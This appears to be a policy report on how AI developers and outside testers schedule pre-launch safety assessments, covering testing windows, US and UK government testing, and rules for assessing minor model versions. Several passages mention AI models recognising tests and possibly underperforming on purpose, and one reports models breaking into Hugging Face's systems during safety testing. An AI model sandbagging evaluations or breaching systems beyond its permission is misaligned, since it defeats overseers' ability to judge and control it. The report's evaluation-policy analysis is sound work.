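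On the longer schedule, training can continue until February 24, but the final checkpoint must be ready the next morning. The experts will have tested a version more than three weeks older, so the schedule includes the automated tests twice.

The shorter schedule cuts only one day from the initial automated tests but cuts expert testing from ten days to three. The experts may run each task once, but they will have little chance to improve the prompts and tools and try again. The schedule sets aside no time to investigate a strange result. Red teamers have two days to break the safeguards, and if they succeed on the second day, engineers won't have time to fix the safeguards and have the fix tested before launch. The assessment therefore relies mostly on automated tests, which the Forum warns often give an incomplete picture.

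Small delays also do more damage on the shorter schedule. If the test servers fail for two days, the longer schedule can use its reserve days to make up the loss, while the shorter one may lose two-thirds of its expert time. Executives who see the report on a Friday will also find it harder to say no to a Monday launch.

Neither schedule is long enough for a large trial with novices. A company that wants one has to run it earlier, on a previous model, or periodically, as the Forum suggests, and then judge how far the results apply to the new model.

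Two weeks may still be enough for a modest update that is far from every threshold. Anthropic sometimes omits trials with human participants for models that don't push the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its risk assessment. But if a company plans a short assessment because it expects a modest update, and the automated tests then show a large jump in capabilities, it has to move the launch date or accept weaker evidence.

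### Time pressure inside companies

The best-known evidence of shortened testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). Testers also often worked on earlier versions instead of the final models, according to *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, Borgmann's short personal summary of the story.

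Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which guarantees only the automated tests. Automation can explain some of the time saved. GPT-4's testing also took six months partly because OpenAI was working out many of its methods as it went. But automation does much less to shorten the work of human experts, so when testing time fell from months to days, the experts probably did less.

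The public evidence for 2026 is more testimony than figures. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. He wrote that the sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson was unusually well placed to see how much time the testers had, but his complaint is about the company's culture in general and does not establish that any particular assessment was too short.

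The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI sometimes takes more time. It took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, much longer than the testing periods reported in 2025, although the testers may not have worked on the model throughout. By early October the company had also delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), a brief item from the Boston radio station Talk 1200.

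A government can also slow a launch. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer. A staggered release helps the assessment only if testers keep working during it and can still stop the next group of customers from getting access.

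## Fitting outside and government testers in before launch

Outside testers, including government bodies, usually examine a model in the same few weeks before launch as the developer's own staff. Their access window is the period before release when they can test the model. In most cases the developer decides when it opens, what the testers can use and when they have to finish.

Outside testers are useful mainly because they have less to gain from a reassuring result. Government testers can also bring national security expertise, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* by the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body.

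### How a window works

Outside testing before launch depends on companies agreeing to it. Some testers have standing agreements, which can save time because the lawyers can settle confidentiality before there is a model to test. In May 2026 the US testing body announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said it had updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

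The simplest form of access is an interface through which testers send prompts and read the answers. This is enough for question sets, and testers can also connect the model to tools and give it long tasks. For more thorough work they need other things:

- A low-refusal copy of the model, like the one the developer's own testers use. Without it, they spend part of the window getting past refusals.
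- The model's reasoning traces, which are the text it writes while working out an answer. These can help testers tell whether the model lacked an ability, held back, or noticed that it was in a test.
- The weights, or some way to train the model further. Testers need this to imitate an attacker who steals the weights and retrains the model. Developers have good reason to be reluctant, since a thief could steal any extra copy, but they can run the training on their own servers at the testers' request.

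How much testers can use a model matters as much as what kind of access they have. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that researchers often share a single interface with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. If a set of tests takes 20,000 requests and the interface allows 4,000 a day, one group working alone would finish in five days. Four groups sharing the interface, each with a similar set of tests, would need 20 days, so a one-week testing window would end with most of their work undone.

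The developer normally learns the results before the public and includes a summary in the system card. METR, for example, had preliminary results on GPT-5 on August 1, 2025, six days before OpenAI released the model. That may be enough time to adjust a filter but probably not to retrain a model.

Private testers can't stop a launch, but they can decline to vouch for the model. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26, before the February 5 launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Anyone judging whether a model had adequate outside testing should therefore check that the testers reached a conclusion, as well as that they had access.

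There are arguments against letting testers veto a launch. The AI Security Institute considered the science too new for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A veto would also make a false alarm much more harmful, and companies that now invite testers voluntarily might stop.

### How long testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the best public list of access times. Miclchen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, made spot checks and corrections, and advises readers who need verified figures to consult the original documents. Most entries quote a system card or a tester's report, and the table gives the clearest entries. SecureBio is a biosecurity organization, and CAISI was the name of the US testing body at the time.

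| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access from four weeks before launch |
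| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Some of these figures give the time between access and launch, and others give the time testers spent working. As miclchen points out, testers who get access seven days before launch don't necessarily have seven days to test.

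Axios reported in July that some testers now get days where they once had weeks. The list isn't enough to confirm or refute this, because METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 7 days for GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, while the UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week to three working days. The list also omits the many models for which nobody disclosed a duration, and it ends in April 2026. GPT-4 is a poor baseline too, because its system card doesn't state how long any of the outside experts had access.

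Whether a week is enough depends on what the testers want to do in it. The AI Security Institute described three levels of testing and its estimates for each:

- Light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks. They add attacks and prompts designed for the particular model, and some work by experts.
- The deepest tests take several weeks and can include trials with human participants.

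The institute planned to start with light tests and go deeper if the results were concerning or surprising. By these estimates, its three days with Opus 4.6 were enough to run automated tests, but not to check and report the results in the usual way or to follow up a surprising one with deeper tests. The estimates are old and the institute may be faster now, but larger tests also use more computing power than they did then.

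### The American arrangement

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a separate route for government testing of hacking ability only. According to the text on the White House website, several agencies develop a classified benchmark and a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model exceeds the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

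The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could give the government two days and still meet the terms. They are also counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. An earlier draft in May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

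The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. When the administration finished the voluntary framework in August, a White House official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also declined to disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. The White House had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

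The government has reasonable grounds for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on published tasks, and the tasks might help attackers. These grounds don't explain why it needs to hide the procedure, such as how long reviews last and what happens after a bad result. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a developer that claims to have taken part did so properly.

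Officials told companies in August that the reviews would cover only closed models, whose developers keep control of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) and GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. The order has no such limit. Excluding open models is odd from a safety point of view, because a company can't recall weights once it has published them.

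The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA director's role in both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because no outside expert can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Their assessment would add a step to an already short testing period, but they could do much of it before any particular model arrives.

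The government's specialist testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a small organization with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others hope the connection will bring more influence and money.

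The executive order does not mention the center. Commerce helps design the framework through the center's parent institute, but the order doesn't list it among those the NSA director must consult when designating a model. A model that is weak at hacking but dangerous in biology would not qualify as "covered", so government testing of it before launch would depend on the center's own agreements with developers.

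In September, Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). ABC News reported that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies' compliance.

### Whether the government can delay a launch

The order doesn't let the US government hold back a model, but in practice the government has more influence than the text suggests. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that OpenAI agreed to the government's June request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. The request followed the export control order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so OpenAI had a recent example of what the government could do without a licensing law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief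 executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Accounts of current practice conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of early-access partners, according to a CNBC report summarized in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. But an administration official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts may be accurate if companies are agreeing to requests they could legally refuse. A company planning a launch should allow for such a request, though no published rule specifies how long a delay could last.

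### The UK institute's position

The UK AI Security Institute can't compel a company to share a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, and only legislation could change this (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had completed their own reviews. The reason it gave was "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

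The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph story summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is longer than most of the access times in the table, so a developer could have finished its outside testing and launched a model without the institute seeing it.

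The request would also have caused trouble as a permanent rule. If US agencies took 30 days and the institute then took four weeks, a developer would have to finish its model about two months before launch. The developer would probably shorten the institute's window instead, even though the institute has about eight times the American center's budget. Testing in parallel would avoid this, provided that each tester had enough access to the model.

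### A fixed minimum or a flexible window

Many testers would like a guaranteed minimum amount of testing time. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, states that testers often need at least 20 business days for substantially new systems. According to miclchen, the EU's code of practice calls the same period appropriate for most severe risks and evaluation methods. GPT-5 is the only model in the table whose tester is known to have had access that far before launch, and METR's work on it lasted three weeks.

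A guaranteed period would also reduce the testers' dependence on the companies. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He saw short windows and limited access as consequences of this. A tester who has to ask for every extra day may also be less willing to publish an unwelcome result.

Developers have some good objections. A company that releases an update every four weeks would always have a four-week window open, often for changes that make little difference. Customers would wait longer, and competitors that skip outside testing would gain an advantage. If the model is good at finding security flaws, a delay also holds up defenders who could use it to repair their systems. The release version also may not exist four weeks before launch.

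The six-week schedule for a launch on March 15, 2027 shows the last problem. If outside testers start on February 3, when the low-refusal copy is ready, and finish on March 3, before the assessment team writes its report, they have 21 working days. But training continues until February 24, so they can spend only the last five days on the final checkpoint. They should use those days to repeat their most informative tests. On the two-week schedule, outside testers would have at most seven working days in total.

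The American window could begin even earlier. If the company planned to give the model to trusted partners on March 1 and offered the government the full 30 days, access would start on January 30, before the assessment team had chosen a checkpoint. The government would be testing a model that still had almost four weeks of training left.

A flexible testing window works well when the model is unremarkable and both sides can agree that a few days are enough. But if early results are worrying, the testers have to ask for more time just before launch, when the company most wants to go ahead. It would probably be better to guarantee a minimum testing period for new models and a shorter one for small updates, with an automatic extension if the light tests give a surprising result. The UK institute's three levels of testing would fit this arrangement well.

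The agreement also has to specify how to count the testing period. The count should start when the testers have working access to the promised version, and stop if the interface fails or the developer replaces the model. Each group also needs its own usage allowance. Otherwise a developer can provide 20 days of access but only enough usage for a few days of testing.

More time won't help testers who lack good tests. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one requiring models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testers have to raise that money and build the test long before testing begins.

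### What a window before launch leaves out

Even a long testing window covers only the time the developer sets aside before launch. The company may have been using the model internally for weeks by then. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside testing in the last week before release could not have prevented this.

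Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, as saying that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". A capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests, so some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. This would give earlier warning, but the Hugging Face breach shows that testing can be dangerous too. Chan agreed that earlier testing would help but warned that it is hard to build a secure container for something much smarter than its builders.

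If a company never plans to release a model, the testing period before launch may never begin. The American order partly addresses this by letting developers ask the government to assess a model still under development. But they don't have to ask, and the 30 days of access still depend on a planned release to partners.

Testing only before launch also misses any abilities a model gains later. The AI Security Institute therefore suggested further tests when a model receives a significant update or feature, or when outside research makes it more capable. It also suggested testing during training if a model passes the previous best. Regularly scheduled assessments or evaluators placed inside companies could cover some of these moments.

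Launch dates also determine when testers are busy. If three companies release models in the same week, the same few specialists have to divide their time among the three models, even if each company offered a reasonable testing window. A month later, they may have no new model to examine.

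## Deciding how much testing a minor version needs

A minor version is an updated model that a developer releases with a small change of name or number, usually after training an existing model further. These releases now come every few weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and two cheaper models, Sol and Luna, later that month, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. On October 7 it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for an update to those two models. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26 and GPT-6.2 on November 17.

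The last three releases came about three weeks apart. If each had received a full six-week assessment, OpenAI's testers would have been working on two at a time without a break, and each assessment would probably have been shallower.

Anthropic had trouble even with a much slower timetable. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risk, called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that in the policy's first year it finished one round three days late so that its teams could improve their elicitation. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

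But if minor versions get no tests, small gains can add up unnoticed, and the developer learns about a new ability from its customers or from an attack.

More testing also gives outsiders more to read. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* covers only what changed, because system cards of more than 200 pages now appear so often. A developer has to test some updates more than others, and it needs a rule for deciding which ones.

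### What a version number hides

Companies choose version numbers largely for their customers, and no standard connects the number to the amount of training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra "our new frontier model", though the version number rose by only 0.2. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 both end in ".1", but Anthropic considered Opus 4.1 too small a change to need a full assessment and described Mythos 5.1 as advancing the frontier.

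A developer can spend months further training the same pretrained model on programming or science, or let it reason for longer before answering, which may take no training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, a more powerful version with the same number. Adding new tools may not change the version number either. OpenAI kept the name GPT-6 Astra when it built its always-on agents on that model.

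A minor version's price can matter too. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, Terra performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional computer tasks, at a tenth of the price per token (a token is a short piece of text). The benchmark doesn't measure hacking, but if Terra also matched Astra at hacking, an attacker with a fixed budget could make about ten times as many attempts with Terra.

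Testers should therefore ignore the number and work from a written record of what changed.

### Anthropic's "notably more capable" rule

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic had an unusually precise rule for deciding which models needed a full assessment, which it called a comprehensive assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first ran a preliminary assessment to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if at least one of two conditions held:

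- The model was "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which Anthropic "defined as 4x or more in Effective Compute".
- "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated." Anthropic measured this in calendar time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) used the same wording. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. The policy stated that "no further testing is necessary" for a model below the standard.

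Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Under Anthropic's definition, a fourfold increase means that the new model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times the training computation. Suppose a company trains a model with twice the computation of its last fully assessed model, and better algorithms get 1.5 times as much out of each unit. Effective compute has risen about threefold, which is less than fourfold, so the model doesn't need a full assessment. If the next version reaches four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, it does need one, even though its effective compute is only a third higher than the previous version's.

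The rule had several strengths. Like Google DeepMind's current procedure, it compared each model with the last fully assessed one. It also didn't depend on a launch. Anthropic applied the preliminary assessment to existing models as needed, and aimed to finish the comprehensive one within about a month of a model's reaching the standard. If a model was barely below a capability threshold, the officer could set a stricter limit, keeping further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

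The main weakness of Anthropic's rule was how it measured further training. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, and called the method an open research question. It had no good measure of how much fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools added, so it counted months instead. Under such a rule, a company that spent ten times as much on further training as it did the year before could still wait six months before testing again.

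Averaging could also hide a model's large improvement in one dangerous subject. Anthropic planned to calculate effective compute from a weighted combination of datasets, including coding and science, and that combined figure might rise only slightly.

Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, replaced these rules on February 24, 2026. It introduced Risk Reports every three to six months, and in May version 3.3 refined how the company updates its view of individual models between reports. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that one reason for the rewrite was that reaching a higher capability threshold brought burdensome duties, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Any rule for sorting updates gives the people who want to launch a similar incentive.

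### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI also said it beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. Researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its transparency standards.

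*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's fuller reason: GPT-4.1 didn't introduce new kinds of input or output or new ways of interacting with the model, and it didn't surpass the company's reasoning model o3. This argument is reasonable. OpenAI assessed o3 in all three of the categories it tracks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and found it below the "High" threshold in each, so a weaker model would probably be below those thresholds too.

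However, OpenAI published no comparison of the two models' dangerous capabilities when it launched GPT-4.1. A model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, and GPT-4.1 was strong in programming, which is useful for hacking.

The argument also doesn't address how readily the model helps people who want to do harm. SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from alarming results. But the scores released when GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May were also mixed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and GPT-4o-mini, and 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people. Programmers could have used those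 scores a month earlier, when they were deciding whether to add their own filters.

Without a system card, outsiders had no way to know whether OpenAI had skipped the tests or run a quick check and found nothing. The company also decides for itself which of its models count as frontier models.

### Claude Opus 4.1 and other partial assessments

Anthropic handled a similar case more openly. It released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4, which had received a comprehensive assessment. In an addendum to the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic concluded that the update met neither condition of its rule. It ran some automated tests anyway and kept the stronger safeguards it had introduced with Opus 4.

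Readers could see which model Anthropic had used for comparison, which rule it had applied and what it had concluded. They still had to trust the company's measurement of effective compute, but they knew what to ask about it.

OpenAI has since used addenda in much the same way. For GPT-5.1, it reported updated baseline safety metrics, with new tests for conversations involving mental health problems or emotional dependence on the chatbot. A month later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as before, a description that is useful only with a list of the differences.

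OpenAI also published an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports new results on refusals, jailbreaks, false statements, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It also includes a test of whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, a planted temptation, while working on difficult hacking problems. These tests mostly measure how the model behaves, so they can't replace tests of what it can do, particularly for a model that matches GPT-6 Astra on some tasks.

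### Two point releases from autumn 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten weeks after version 5.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions faster output and lower prices, but also reports that the model formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic assessed this version extensively. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, says the card covers biological threats, autonomy and cyberattacks, and includes a METR report on the model's capabilities. Anthropic wrote its update on alignment risk as a "delta", a list of changes from its earlier analysis.

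This is a sensible division. Testers can rerun biology questions in a few days, whereas the case that a model won't cause harm by itself also depends on monitoring, permissions and other facts that may not have changed since the last version. But a delta has to explain how each change affects the old conclusion. Anthropic's investigators found signs that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Without that estimate, a reader can't judge how far the earlier analysis still applies.

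OpenAI also assessed GPT-6.2 Astra afresh, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has results for all three tracked categories. The model again met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in biology and chemistry, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). It also became the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI would have missed this if it had exempted point releases from testing. GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day under the same version number, did not reach the self-improvement threshold.

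In biology, by contrast, OpenAI's tests for the High level showed a slight decline, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes rather than a clear jump. A developer looking only at these scores might have carried over its previous biology assessment.

That would have been a mistake, because the model's refusals had weakened. SecureBio tested an early variant with the outer filters switched off and asked it for help evading DNA order screening. The variant rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public probably would not have got this help. But the early variant had nearly lost one layer of protection in a domain where the model was hardly more capable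 than before.

| Release | Tested afresh | Carried over or skipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No safety report at launch; some safety scores in May | System card skipped |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Some automated tests | Comprehensive assessment skipped; Opus 4's safeguards kept |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Biology, autonomy and cyber tests; METR report | Alignment risk analysis carried over, with changes listed |
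| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | All three tracked categories; refusals and jailbreaks | No tracked category skipped |

### A procedure for sorting updates

These cases suggest sorting each update by domain and treating safeguards separately from capabilities. The comparison should be with a reference model, meaning the fully tested model against which the developer measures a new version. The work could go as follows:

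1. The team that built the update lists everything that has changed since the reference model: training, reasoning time, tools, safeguards, price and who can use it.
2. The testers check the list for changes that always need a full assessment. These would include a new pretraining run, plans to publish the weights, and the passing of six months since the last full assessment.
3. For any other update that could affect what the model does, they run a quick automated check in every dangerous domain, and on refusals and jailbreaks. They use the tools and reasoning time that customers will get.
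4. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date assigns the update to one of three levels and records the reasons.

| Level | When it applies | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | The list contains a change that always needs it, or the quick check shows large rises in most domains | New automated and expert tests in every domain, new safeguard tests and a written decision |
| Partial | A score rises beyond its margin, training concentrated on a dangerous skill, the reference model was near a threshold, or refusals weakened | New expert tests or safeguard tests where the problem lies; for every older result, the checkpoint, the date and the reason it still applies |
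| None | Every score stays within its margin, refusals hold up, and no reason for a partial assessment applies | The list of changes, the quick-check scores and the name of the person who approved the decision |

The margin is the largest rise in a test score that the developer has decided in advance to treat as unimportant. The test needs enough questions to detect a rise of that size. A change that can't affect the model's behavior, such as a new layout for the chat window, needs only the list.

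A model near a threshold needs stricter testing because even a small gain could take it across. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The next version of such a model should always get at least some testing in that domain.

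The six-month limit, Anthropic's old figure, is fairly arbitrary, and a company whose models improve quickly should choose a shorter one. Some limit is necessary because partial assessments test a model's abilities separately. A version that plans better might give more useful help with a biological attack even if it knows no more biology, and a test of biology questions could miss that.

Sorting can also go wrong if the model has become better at recognizing tests. Equal scores are then weaker evidence of equal ability, since the new version may be deliberately underperforming. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment scores, which were mostly close to GPT-6 Astra's although the newer model showed more signs of evaluation awareness. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign of losing ground on alignment. This may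 be too pessimistic for simple capability questions, where a model has less obvious reason to underperform. Still, a marked rise in evaluation awareness is a good reason for experts to review an update that would otherwise pass.

When in doubt, the developer should choose the higher level of testing. An unnecessary partial assessment takes a week or two of expert time, but skipping a necessary one could let a dangerous ability reach the public.

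### Sorting an invented update

Suppose the model planned for launch on March 15, 2027 was version 3.0, and the company now wants to release version 3.1 on June 14. Version 3.1 has had further training on programming and can spend twice as long reasoning. The pretrained model, the tools and the outer filters are unchanged. Version 3.0 was close to the company's threshold for automating AI research.

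Nothing on the list of changes calls for a full assessment, so the testers run the quick check.

| Quick check | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Change allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology questions answered correctly | 61% | 62% | Up 3 points |
| Hacking tasks completed | 40% | 52% | Up 3 points |
| AI research tasks completed | 35% | 37% | Up 3 points |
| Dangerous requests refused | 98% | 93% | Down 2 points |

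The update needs a partial assessment. Experts have to test its hacking ability because the score rose 12 points. They also have to test its ability to do AI research. That score stayed within the margin, but version 3.0 was near the threshold and the new training focused on a closely related skill.

The company can reuse its expert results on biology, because the quick check used the longer reasoning time and the score barely changed. But it has to retest the biology safeguards, because the model now complies with 7% of dangerous requests instead of 2%. The engineers have to repair the refusals, and then the red teamers have to attack the repaired version.

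If the quick check takes two days, the expert tests five, the safeguard work three, and the report and decision two, the assessment takes 12 working days, whereas the full one took 30. If the experts find that version 3.1 can complete an attack that version 3.0 could not, the company should extend the assessment to the other domains and postpone the launch.

Once version 3.1 has passed, it becomes the reference model for hacking and AI research, while version 3.0 remains the reference model for biology. The company has to keep track of which model applies to each area, or the team working on version 3.2 may compare its biology scores with those of a version that no biologist examined. Any version released after mid-September will need a full assessment regardless of its scores, because six months will have passed since the last full assessment.

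## Arguing that a new version is no more capable than a tested one

A developer that reuses old test results for an update is claiming that the new version does not exceed its reference model in any dangerous capability, and that a full assessment is therefore unnecessary. The invented company made such a no-more-capable claim when it reused its experts' biology results for version 3.1.

The claim is a small safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the case is valid. The burden of proof is on the developer, because reviewers assume a system is unsafe until they see a convincing argument that it isn't. People inside a company easily assume an update is safe because the previous version caused no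 trouble.

### The four premises

Similar scores don't show by themselves that an update is safe. The full argument needs four premises:

1. The developer assessed the reference model properly and had good grounds for judging its risk acceptable.
2. The new version does not exceed the reference model in any relevant capability.
3. The new version's tools, users and safeguards are no riskier than the reference model's.
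4. Nothing else about the threat has changed since the assessment.

If all four are true, the new version's risk is acceptable too. If even one is false, the conclusion may be false.

First, the reference model may have been poorly assessed. For example, testers using clumsy tools might measure its hacking ability at 40% when a skilled attacker could get 60% out of it. If the new version also scores 40% with the same tools, the comparison is accurate, but both models are more dangerous than the company believes. Further comparisons between them won't reveal the mistake.

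A record of safe use can't fully replace a proper assessment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that matches or beats two earlier versions on safety benchmarks. Both earlier versions have run safely for over a year, so the developer infers that the new one is safe. A year of safe use is good evidence about common failures, such as wrong answers, but much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a model that could help build a biological weapon might easily go a year without anyone using it for that.

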